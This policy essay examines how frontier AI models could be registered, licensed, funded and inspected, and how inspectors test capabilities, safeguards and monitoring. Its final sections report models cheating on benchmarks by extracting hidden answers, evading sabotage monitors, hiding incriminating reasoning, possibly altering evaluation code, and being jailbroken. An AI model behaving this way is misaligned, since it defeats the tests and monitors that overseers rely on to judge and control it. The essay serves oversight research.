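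The European Union registers models. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold for systemic risk, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. Since companies plan their computing before a large run, the second condition can apply while the model is still in training. The notification must include information showing that the model meets the threshold. The developer can also argue against the presumption of systemic risk, and may keep selling the model even if the Commission rejects its arguments. The Commission keeps a public list of models with systemic risk and can add models that developers failed to report. The AI Act sets no fee for any of this.

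A licensing office would need both lists. It would need each company's owners, addresses and contacts to know whom to inspect and where to send orders, and the models to know what it is licensing. The hypothetical newcomer from the previous section, which had no revenue, would at first be on none of the three American lists, because they cover only large developers. The EU would learn of the newcomer's model once it was offered there.

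### Why this looks like a license

Under the operative sentence in each text, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid the fee. A licensing statute would use almost the same words. This prohibition is broader than many licensing proposals, since "develop" covers training and "operate" presumably covers internal use.

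The government does not decide whether a developer may register. Suppose a developer's own tests show that its new model gives reliable help with making a nerve agent, and the developer has no working safeguard. It can still comply fully with the registration section by filing its names, addresses, owners and contacts and paying the fee. The official who receives the filing can insist on a missing office address, but cannot refuse the filing because of the test results, attach a condition to it, or remove the developer from the list later. Other parts of the law may still apply, such as the duty to follow a published framework, but they do not affect the registration.

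The penalties for not registering are also those of a paperwork offense, with fines of $1,000 a day in the states and $10,000 a day under the federal bill.

Still, the form of the prohibition is useful to anyone who wants a license later. A legislature could keep the sentence and add one more condition, such as a favorable inspection report or an approved safety case. Opponents of licensing therefore have reason to watch amendments to these sections closely, but supporters have less reason to count the existing registers as progress on safety, because the effect on safety would depend on a condition that nobody has yet added.

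### What the fees may pay for

None of the three texts sets an amount. New York charges large developers "in pro rata shares" for the operating expenses of administering the RAISE Act, including indirect costs. Illinois also charges pro rata shares, based on the agency's estimate for the current year, and adds any deficit from earlier years. The Illinois fee is nonrefundable unless the agency indicates otherwise, so a developer that left the state in February would probably still pay for the year.

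Neither statute defines "pro rata". Developers could pay equal shares, or shares based on their revenue, computing power or number of models. The choice could change a company's bill by a factor of ten or more, so it is the most important open question about the fee for a company deciding whether to register in New York.

If DIGIT split the whole $10.4 million budget equally among six developers in one year, each would owe about $1.7 million. The number of developers is only a guess, and the real assessments may well be lower because part of the money is for computer systems that will last for years.

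For licensing, the scope of the fee matters more than its size. In New York and Illinois, the fee covers administration of the whole law, so if either legislature added inspections, developers would automatically pay for the inspectors. The FRONTIER Act's fee covers only the expenses of administering "this subsection", which means taking in the statements, publishing the list and collecting the fee itself. The Under Secretary could not use it to pay the staff who read incident reports or license the independent verification organizations, let alone a team to examine models. Congress would have to fund that work from the general budget every year. Replacing "this subsection" with "this Act" would remove the limit.

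The federal fee clause has a second gap. Federal agencies must generally pay the money they collect into the Treasury unless a statute allows them to keep and spend it. The subsection requires the Under Secretary to charge enough to offset expenses, but it does not expressly allow the office to keep the proceeds. A statute meant to fund an inspectorate from fees would have to clearly authorize the office to keep and spend them.

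New York has found money other than developers' fees for the work that most resembles inspection. The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, at Binghamton University, will independently evaluate advanced systems and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. The Paypers reports that the center has $55 million in donations and capital. Because it depends on donations, it could run out of money.

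### Two older regulators that live on fees

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) charges for its work in two ways. It bills applicants and license holders by the hour for work on their case, such as reviewing an application or inspecting a plant. In fiscal year 2025 the standard rate was a little over $300 an hour. The NRC divides most of its remaining costs among license holders as annual fees, which came to more than $5 million for each operating power reactor. The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, which became law in January 2019, requires the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget through these two kinds of fee, apart from certain excluded activities. Fees supply more than four-fifths of the total budget.

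The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges fees for both applications and approved products. In fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, a company paid about $4.7 million to apply for approval of a new drug with clinical data. The fee was due at application, whatever the FDA later decided. Companies also paid about $442,000 a year for each approved prescription drug covered by the fee program, up to a limit. User fees of all kinds supply a little under half of the FDA's budget and roughly two-thirds of its spending on human drugs.

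Both agencies spread their costs over many more payers than a frontier AI regulator would have. The United States has more than 90 operating reactors and hundreds of drug companies, but it may have only about six large frontier developers, which makes it harder to choose a fee formula.

### Dividing the bill among six developers

Suppose a registry costs $600,000 a year, enough for a few officials and a website. Six developers sharing the cost equally would each pay $100,000, a negligible amount for any of them. An inspectorate of about 200 people, at $300,000 each including overheads, would cost $60 million a year. Each developer would then pay $10 million, about twice the annual fee for a nuclear reactor. That is still small for a company with tens of billions in revenue, but not for the smallest of the six.

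The table shows three ways to divide the $60 million among the six companies. It assumes that the companies have a combined revenue of $100 billion and that the inspectors bill 150,000 hours at $400 an hour. The smallest company accounts for 30,000 of those hours because it is applying for a license for an unusual and risky model.

| Company's annual revenue | Equal shares | In proportion to revenue | By the hour |
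|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $10 million | $30 million | $18 million |
| $30 billion | $10 million | $18 million | $12 million |
| $12 billion | $10 million | $7.2 million | $9 million |
| $5 billion | $10 million | $3 million | $6 million |
| $2 billion | $10 million | $1.2 million | $3 million |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $0.6 million | $12 million |

Equal shares are easy to calculate and hard to dispute, but they favor the companies that already lead the market. The smallest company pays 1% of its revenue, while the largest pays 0.02%. A new entrant with no sales would owe $10 million.

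A fee proportional to revenue costs every company 0.06% of its revenue, but it has little to do with the work of inspection, because a company with modest sales can build a model that takes inspectors months to understand. The regulator must also decide which revenue to count. A search engine or an online store can bring in far more than the AI models of the same corporate group, and the state laws include affiliates when they measure a developer's size.

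Hourly billing charges each company for the staff time it requires. A developer with clear records and a well-organized safety case would pay less, but a company paying $400 an hour also has a reason to avoid asking questions and to give inspectors no more than they ask for. New reactor companies complained about the NRC's hourly fees for years, and in 2024 Congress ordered a lower rate for applicants with advanced designs, which is now less than half the standard rate. Income from hourly fees also falls when there are fewer applications, but the agency still has to pay its experts.

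The NRC's combination of annual and hourly charges would suit AI better than any single formula. Annual charges based on AI revenue could pay for the permanent staff, including those who visit companies between applications, and hourly charges could pay for reviews of particular models. Early meetings should be free, because the regulator wants to hear about a dangerous capability as soon as the developer suspects it.

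With so few developers paying, the departure of one can substantially raise the others' fees under any formula. If one of the six leaves the market, equal shares rise from $10 million to $12 million. Under the revenue formula, everyone else's fee doubles if the largest developer leaves.

### Whether paying buys favor

An agency that depends on fees from the companies it regulates may start to treat them as customers. The FDA is the best case to study because Congress introduced drug user fees in 1992 as an explicit trade, in which companies paid and the agency committed to deadlines for faster reviews. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry before each renewal.

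The General Accounting Office found that the agency's median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001 (*Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities*, 2002). The share of new drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons rose slightly, from 3.10% of those approved in the eight years before the fees took effect to 3.47% in the eight years after. Withdrawals are rare enough that a difference this small could easily be chance.

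In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that FDA approvals clustered in the last two months before the review deadline. Drugs approved in those months were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later, such as a withdrawal or a new warning of the most severe kind. FDA staff disputed some of the data, and the size of the effect remains uncertain. But the pattern is plausible, because a reviewer who has run out of time and found nothing clearly wrong will find it easier to approve a drug than to refuse it, even though either decision meets the deadline.

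Evidence also suggests that faster approvals did more good than harm. Philipson and colleagues, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), estimated that faster approvals under the fee program saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety took away at most 56,000. This is a good argument for medicines, because delay kills people who are already ill. It is weaker for frontier models, because a single wrong approval could cause most of the harm that the license exists to prevent.

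The FDA's record is therefore stronger evidence against deadlines and periodic bargaining than against fees as such. The early fee laws also let the FDA spend drug fees on reviewing applications but, until 2002, not on watching for problems after approval. The fees therefore expanded only the review part of its safety work, while monitoring after approval had to compete for ordinary appropriations. The FRONTIER Act's fee has the same defect in a more extreme form.

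The American AI statutes have so far avoided the worst of the FDA's bargain, because their fees don't expire and their registration sections don't tie payment to a deadline for the agency. The danger for an AI regulator is having so few payers. Under the revenue formula above, the largest company supplies half the budget, and the agency's director would know that revoking its license could lose the agency $30 million. The Illinois deficit clause offers partial protection by letting the agency recover a shortfall from the remaining developers the following year. But those developers would then be paying for their competitor's punishment, so it would be better for the Treasury to cover the gap.

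## Choosing the inspectors and giving them access

Anyone who pays, appoints or dismisses an inspector, or decides which files the inspector sees, can influence the result. The inspectors in current laws, bills and voluntary agreements are government staff, government-licensed private assessors, auditors hired by the developer, and evaluators who work inside the company at its invitation.

| Inspector | Who pays | Who can end the engagement | What the inspector may see | Who receives the findings |
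|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government staff (EU AI Office) | EU budget | The government | The model, including its source code | The European Commission |
| Licensed assessor (IVO under the FRONTIER Act) | Probably the developer | Commerce, by revoking the license; the bill does not address dismissal by the developer | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Commerce and the developer, at the same time |
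| Hired auditor (Illinois) | The developer | The developer | Records needed to check compliance | The developer, which sends the state a redacted copy |
| Embedded evaluator (METR at Anthropic) | Funding rules unsettled | Either side, since the arrangement is voluntary | Most of what the company's own risk staff see | The company and the public, with some redactions |

### Inspectors on the public payroll

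The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, has had enforceable powers to evaluate them since August 2026. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can demand access to a model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. It can also appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses access. The office may evaluate a model when documents from the developer leave the developer's compliance in doubt, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the office's scientific panel, but these powers do not provide for routine inspection.

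The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has no such powers. It tests models before release under voluntary agreements, so a company that dislikes the results can stop supplying models. CSIS reports that these agreements now cover Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants government review of the most advanced models to be mandatory. He has said that third-party audits alone are not enough, according to amuse on X, a newsletter that relays Washington Examiner reporting. The main advantage of his approach is that developers could not choose their inspectors. Hiring would be the main difficulty, because most people who can do this work already have jobs at the companies they would inspect.

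The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed its own inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. It normally assigns at least two to each site. They live nearby, work at the plant every day and report to the NRC, which recovers the cost through its fees. The operator must give them office space and the same immediate access as regular employees, and may not warn its staff that an inspector is coming. The operator cannot dismiss them, and the NRC rotates them to keep them from growing too close to the people they inspect.

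Even inspectors permanently stationed at a site can miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. NRC staff had seen signs of a leak for years without recognizing the damage it was causing. An AI inspector would also have to recognize which of many small anomalies matter. Being on site would matter less at an AI company, where an inspector would mostly need an account with access to the code, monitoring logs and internal messages.

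### How an IVO would get its license and do its work

The FRONTIER Act would have private organizations carry out the most demanding inspection. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, an applicant for an IVO license would first send a plan to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan would describe the applicant's benchmarks and methods, how it would update them, how it would prescribe corrections and check that the developer made them, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary could grant the license only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate. The bill leaves the details of independence to regulations on conflicts of interest and funding, due 180 days after enactment.

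Developers that already qualify as very large would have a year to retain an IVO, starting when the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO with capacity to take a client. If nobody qualified for a license, the duty would never begin. The year would start for all of these developers at once, even if the first IVO had room for only one client.

The developer would have to give the IVO timely access to unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems and anything else the IVO reasonably needed. The developer could impose confidentiality and security rules, but only narrow ones that protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to describe any serious limit on its access in its report.

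The IVO would report at least every six months, and more often if it judged the risks required it. The Under Secretary and the developer would receive the report at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to negotiate over a finding before the government sees it. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the IVO what it had done, or intended to do, about each recommended correction. The IVO would have another seven days to give a signed opinion on whether this was enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to send the Under Secretary a summary that included the opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report.

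If the IVO concluded before its next report that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, it would have to report this within seven days. The developer would then have 21 days from receiving that report to send the Under Secretary its response and the IVO's new opinion. The Under Secretary could also order an ad hoc assessment at any time, for example to reproduce a finding or to follow up a serious incident.

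The bill itself requires the developer to respond to the recommendations but not to adopt them. The Under Secretary's regulations could make some corrections mandatory, and a licensing law could go further by making those corrections conditions of the license.

### What keeps an IVO honest

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if the IVO had a misleading plan, departed from its plan in important ways, lost its independence, neglected its duties, or used methods that technology had made obsolete. The IVO would also lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a correction that the developer failed to make adequately. An IVO would therefore have a strong reason to recommend too many corrections rather than too few. This usefully offsets the wish to please a client, although it may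 lead to long, defensive reports.

The bill makes a licensed IVO immune from claims over catastrophic risk, except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury. The victim would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $2 billion of equipment in a cyberattack by a model would have no claim against the IVO. Some immunity is probably necessary, because no small nonprofit could insure itself against a loss of that size. But it leaves an IVO with little to lose from carelessness except its license, so the threat of revocation has to be credible.

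The weakest part of the scheme is how developers hire IVOs. Each developer picks its own, and the bill does not specify who pays the IVO, how much, or whether the developer may replace it. The bill forbids payment that depends on the result for the separate compliance audit, but not for the IVO's work. Perhaps half a dozen companies would be very large developers, so one client could supply most of an IVO's income. An IVO could meet every formal test of independence when it applied for its license and still depend financially on that client a year later.

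There is good experimental evidence that it matters who chooses and pays the inspector. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other staff recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then cut their pollution. The adequacy of an AI company's safeguards is far harder to measure than smokestack emissions, which makes an assessor's work harder to recheck. It also gives an assessor who wants to please the company more room to be generous, so the case for assigning assessors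 is at least as strong for AI.

Congress could copy most of this design by having the Under Secretary assign an IVO to each developer and pay it from fees. A milder remedy would require developers to disclose when they dismiss an IVO, as American public companies must under securities law when they dismiss an auditor. The company must disclose the dismissal and any recent disagreements within four business days, and ask the auditor whether it agrees with the company's account. A similar rule would at least make it awkward for a developer to fire an IVO after a bad report.

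### Compliance audits and two California designs

Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. According to the National Law Review, the auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts, and must assess the company's internal controls and whether it substantially complies. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy and send both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer can remove material before the state sees the report, and can hire a different auditor the following year.

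The FRONTIER Act would require a similar audit of all large developers. Developers could restrict the auditor's note-taking and copying, and could require the auditor to read documents on the premises. The text is inconsistent about what the government would receive. One subsection gives the Under Secretary the redacted audit report, while another seems to require the developer to send an unredacted copy of anything it redacts for publication.

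AB 1405, a California bill from 2025, would have AI auditors enroll with a state agency, which would publish a list of them and take complaints about misconduct. It would not require any developer to hire an auditor. The bill is useful groundwork, but the agency would not examine auditors' methods as Commerce would examine an IVO's plan.

SB 813, as introduced, was closer to the FRONTIER Act. The state attorney general would designate private bodies based on a plan and could revoke the designation on several of the grounds now in the federal bill. Developers could volunteer for certification, and a certified developer would gain a defense against lawsuits over harm from its model. That defense would give developers a reason to take part, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The FRONTIER Act makes assessment compulsory for very large developers and gives the legal protection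 to the assessor. This is better for victims because they can still sue the developer.

### What became of the September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for such access. Outside groups had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the model could already have caused harm inside the company, and such a test cannot show whether the company's monitoring covers all its systems. The Hugging Face breach arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model would have missed it.

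A small pilot had already shown that inside access can uncover flaws. Between July 21 and August 11, METR and Redwood Research, two safety nonprofits, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine its system for monitoring agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who had to use company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers were not free to reveal that it had done so.

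Publication was also the main dispute in the talks that followed the pledges. Two people familiar with the talks said that as of October 5 both companies were still seeking strict editorial control, according to a Reuters report carried in The Indian Express as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors, and the two sides discussed having employees watch the evaluators. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

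Anthropic has since come reasonably close to keeping its promise with one evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories but cannot veto publication, and METR may publicly dispute the redactions.

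Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The access may be similar, but a bank has no power to remove its examiners.

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic directly funds the evaluation work of Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing the evaluation contract,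 but it could also lose its other business with Anthropic.

OpenAI has fallen further short. On November 16, it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will look for models that covertly work against their developers, METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and its monitoring, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which makes it more of a consultant than an inspector.

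In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the four evaluators credible partners but concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's commitment. Apollo's six researchers will have four months. They may publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently, but they may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

OpenAI also selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but agreed not to hide data merely because it was unfavorable. If an employee not on the approved list contacts the evaluators, they must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry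 it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the four can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI responded that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The restriction on interviews is the most damaging, because a worried employee is often the quickest way to find out what the documents leave out. But employees have reason to be cautious. OpenAI fired three of them this autumn for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva, two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right,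 an evaluator that depends on the company's goodwill cannot protect the people who talk to it. A statute could give inspectors a right to private interviews and forbid retaliation.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-documented failure of delegated inspection is the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. For decades, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorized employees of aircraft manufacturers to do certification work on its behalf. By the time of the MAX, roughly 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this program. Boeing paid them and controlled their careers, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

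The MAX had new flight-control software, MCAS, that could push the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. False readings led to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people. The House Transportation Committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected activation and had judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about this test, and the committee found no sign that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorized employees who responded reported undue pressure.

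Boeing had a conflict of interest, and the FAA had also delegated so much work that its own engineers did not fully understand MCAS, especially after Boeing made the system more powerful late in development. An agency that lacks this understanding cannot tell which work is safe to delegate. Congress responded in December 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the individuals who act for it and by prohibiting companies from interfering with their work.

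An IVO would be more independent than those Boeing employees because it would not work for the developer and would send its reports directly to the government. But Commerce could repeat the FAA's other mistake. An Under Secretary without technical staff could license IVOs and file their reports without being able to judge how careful the assessments were.

### How many people can do this work

Government capacity is small and uneven. Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal year 2026, about what New York budgeted to implement the RAISE Act. The UK's AI Security Institute is much better funded, reporting about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025, but it has no legal power to demand access to a model. The EU AI Office has that power. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them work on other tasks, such as research funding and industrial policy.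 The office planned to spend about €9 million on outside technical help with safety.

There are also few private evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly named seven outside organizations in connection with the recent work: METR, Apollo, Redwood, Transluce, Goodfire, SecureBio and Accenture. Several are small nonprofits or cover only one specialty, and METR works with both companies. The companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Such a rule would protect trade secrets, but it would force METR to choose between the two companies and prevent evaluators from comparing how two companies handle the same risk.

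Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, doubts that six people can audit a frontier laboratory, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents. If six developers each needed a team of 20, they would need 120 specialists in total, about as many technical staff as the UK institute reported. The hypothetical inspectorate of 200 in the previous section would need even more specialists, and would have to compete for them with companies that can pay far higher salaries.

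The newsletter amuse on X warns that if only a few assessors qualify, the wait for one could in effect bar new competitors. The danger is limited under the FRONTIER Act, because only very large developers need an IVO and they can release a model before the IVO reports. It would be serious under a license, since a small company could run out of money while waiting for an inspector. The newsletter proposes published waiting times, written reasons for rejection, and a right to take valid evidence from one assessor to another. These would help, but the right to transfer evidence would also make it easier to shop for a lenient assessor, unless the old assessor's adverse findings had to be transferred too.

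Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, that the state needs a stronger system of evaluators. Before requiring any license, Congress could start building such a system by funding CAISI to hire permanent technical staff and pay outside evaluators for particular tests. The government would then choose the evaluators and have staff who could check their work.

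## Judging whether a model is safe enough

Once inspectors have access to a developer's models and records, they would specify the harm they are worried about, test whether the model could cause it, test the safeguards, examine the company's security and its own use of the model, and then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In 2026, tests were much better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe, which complicates licensing because the applicant has to show safety.

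### Stating the harm

An inspector can test a narrow claim about a model's safety, but not whether the model is "safe" in general. One such claim is that, in the coming year, people without training in biology will not use the model through the company's website to cause an outbreak that kills more than 50 people. Evidence can count against this claim because it specifies the attacker, the route, the size of the harm and the period.

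Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives, a catastrophic risk must involve weapons assistance that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime committed by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from human control. The bill excludes information available in substantially similar form outside foundation models. The inspector therefore has to measure uplift, meaning what the model adds beyond search engines and textbooks. A developer apparently could not excuse a dangerous answer by saying that a competitor's model gives it too.

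Most models need several such claims. For cyberattacks, OpenAI distinguishes between malicious people using the model and the model itself taking unauthorized actions. A filter on customers' requests may address the first risk, but it wouldn't stop an AI agent inside the company from starting an attack nobody requested.

A pass at this stage means only that later evidence could prove the claim wrong.

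### Testing the capability

If the model can't cause the harm even without safeguards, the remaining steps matter much less. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls this argument an inability safety case. Evaluators choose tasks that closely track the abilities an attacker would need, and poor scores count as evidence that the model lacks them. They have to try hard to make the model succeed, turning off its safeguards and giving it good tools and plenty of computing power. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has shown that raising the usual caps on computing power changes the measured capability, so a low score may only reflect too little computing power.

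A model should pass only if it fails at tasks clearly easier than the real attack. The gap in difficulty has to be wide enough to allow for better tools and for the months a license would last.

A test that AISI published on December 1 shows how quickly such a margin can disappear. Zero Energy simulates the well-defended network of a small research company, with no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and the earlier GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. An inspector could have used Sol's results to argue that it lacked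 this ability, but would have learned nothing from them about the next model.

The result could also overstate the models' ability to attack real networks. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the test network had no human defenders, real users or cloud services, and AISI had turned off some Windows protections. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The test proves substantial ability, but not that either model can break into any well-run company. AISI expects that a larger budget or human help could improve the results.

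A model's failures on a test are weaker evidence than its successes. If a model failed in 12 independent runs out of 12, its true success rate could still be as high as 22% (the 95% upper bound). The choice of tasks also matters. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing firm Irregular, reports that the model solved none of the firm's hardest challenges, the "Elite" tier. Yet OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical, the highest cyber level in its safety framework, partly because the model had built a complete attack that escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. An inspector who looked only at the Elite results would have missed this capability.

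A model's test score sometimes depends mostly on how the tester treats cheating. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

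| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

Each treatment is defensible. A model that cheats has not solved the task, but finding a way around a test also takes ability. If a law set the limit at 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be within it under METR's standard method and over it under the other two. METR considered none of the figures robust. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. In an earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR could give an interval of 75 to 350 minutes and call the model a low-risk incremental improvement.

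Even a reliable score doesn't show what a person could do with the model. A randomized trial measures this more directly, but it is slow and needs many people. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks related to producing a virus. The core sequence was completed by 5.2% of those with access to AI models (about four of 77) and 6.6% of those with only the internet (about five of 76). A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better, so the models could have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it.

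A trial would need about 640 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. The models tested would probably be out of date by the time the results appeared, as those from mid-2025 already are.

### Testing the safeguards

If the model has the dangerous ability, the developer has to argue that its safeguards will keep people from using that ability. The evidence comes mostly from attempted jailbreaks, which are prompts or techniques that get a model to ignore its safety rules. A fixed set of known jailbreaks is easy to run and good for comparing models, but tests with attackers who read the model's answers and adjust their approach are a better guide to real misuse.

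OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) scores adaptive attacks over n attempts and counts the defense as successful only if the model gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is the right way to count, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. In a separate test of malicious instructions hidden in outside content, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

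No developer could pass if its safeguards had to be impossible to bypass. In December 2025, the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that AISI had found some way around every system it tested. But the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works generally against a model's rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. A more sensible standard would require that a bypass take more time and skill than the attackers in the original claim have, and that the developer notice and repair it before much harm followed.

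The inspector should record the hours of skilled work behind each successful attack as well as the percentage of attacks that failed. An attack that takes several hours will deter a casual user but not a group that has months. Human hours are becoming a less useful measure, however, because in February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

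Safeguards can also fail soon after they pass testing. According to Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the US government made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release because of a jailbreak. A newer model can also have weaker safeguards than its predecessor. Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra had become worse at resisting some jailbreaks and adjusted which requests the model refuses.

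If the developer plans to publish the weights, the safeguards have to keep working even if someone retrains the model. AISI tested one possible safeguard, removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models. It worked, but not necessarily after fine-tuning.

### Examining security and internal use

After examining the model, the inspector reviews evidence about the company, including the list of people who can copy the weights, the results of break-in attempts by hired testers, and records of what AI agents have done on the company's systems. To pass, the company should show that it can keep the thieves it expects from copying the model, and that its staff would stop a misbehaving agent before it did lasting damage.

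OpenAI says it encrypts saved copies of GPT-6 Astra, tests the model's behavior before allowing internal use, and monitors all work in which the model uses tools. The monitoring system pages people who can stop the model. An inspector can test the monitoring by instructing the model to attempt sabotage and counting how often the monitors catch it. OpenAI did this and found that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors. It also found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, on which much of the monitoring depends.

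A developer's own models could also corrupt the evidence an inspector relies on. In its analysis of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI considered whether a model helping with research might alter evaluation code or results. The next model's safety tests could then be wrong even if no person had falsified them. An inspector would need to rerun some tests on separate systems, using code that the developer's agents had not written or changed.

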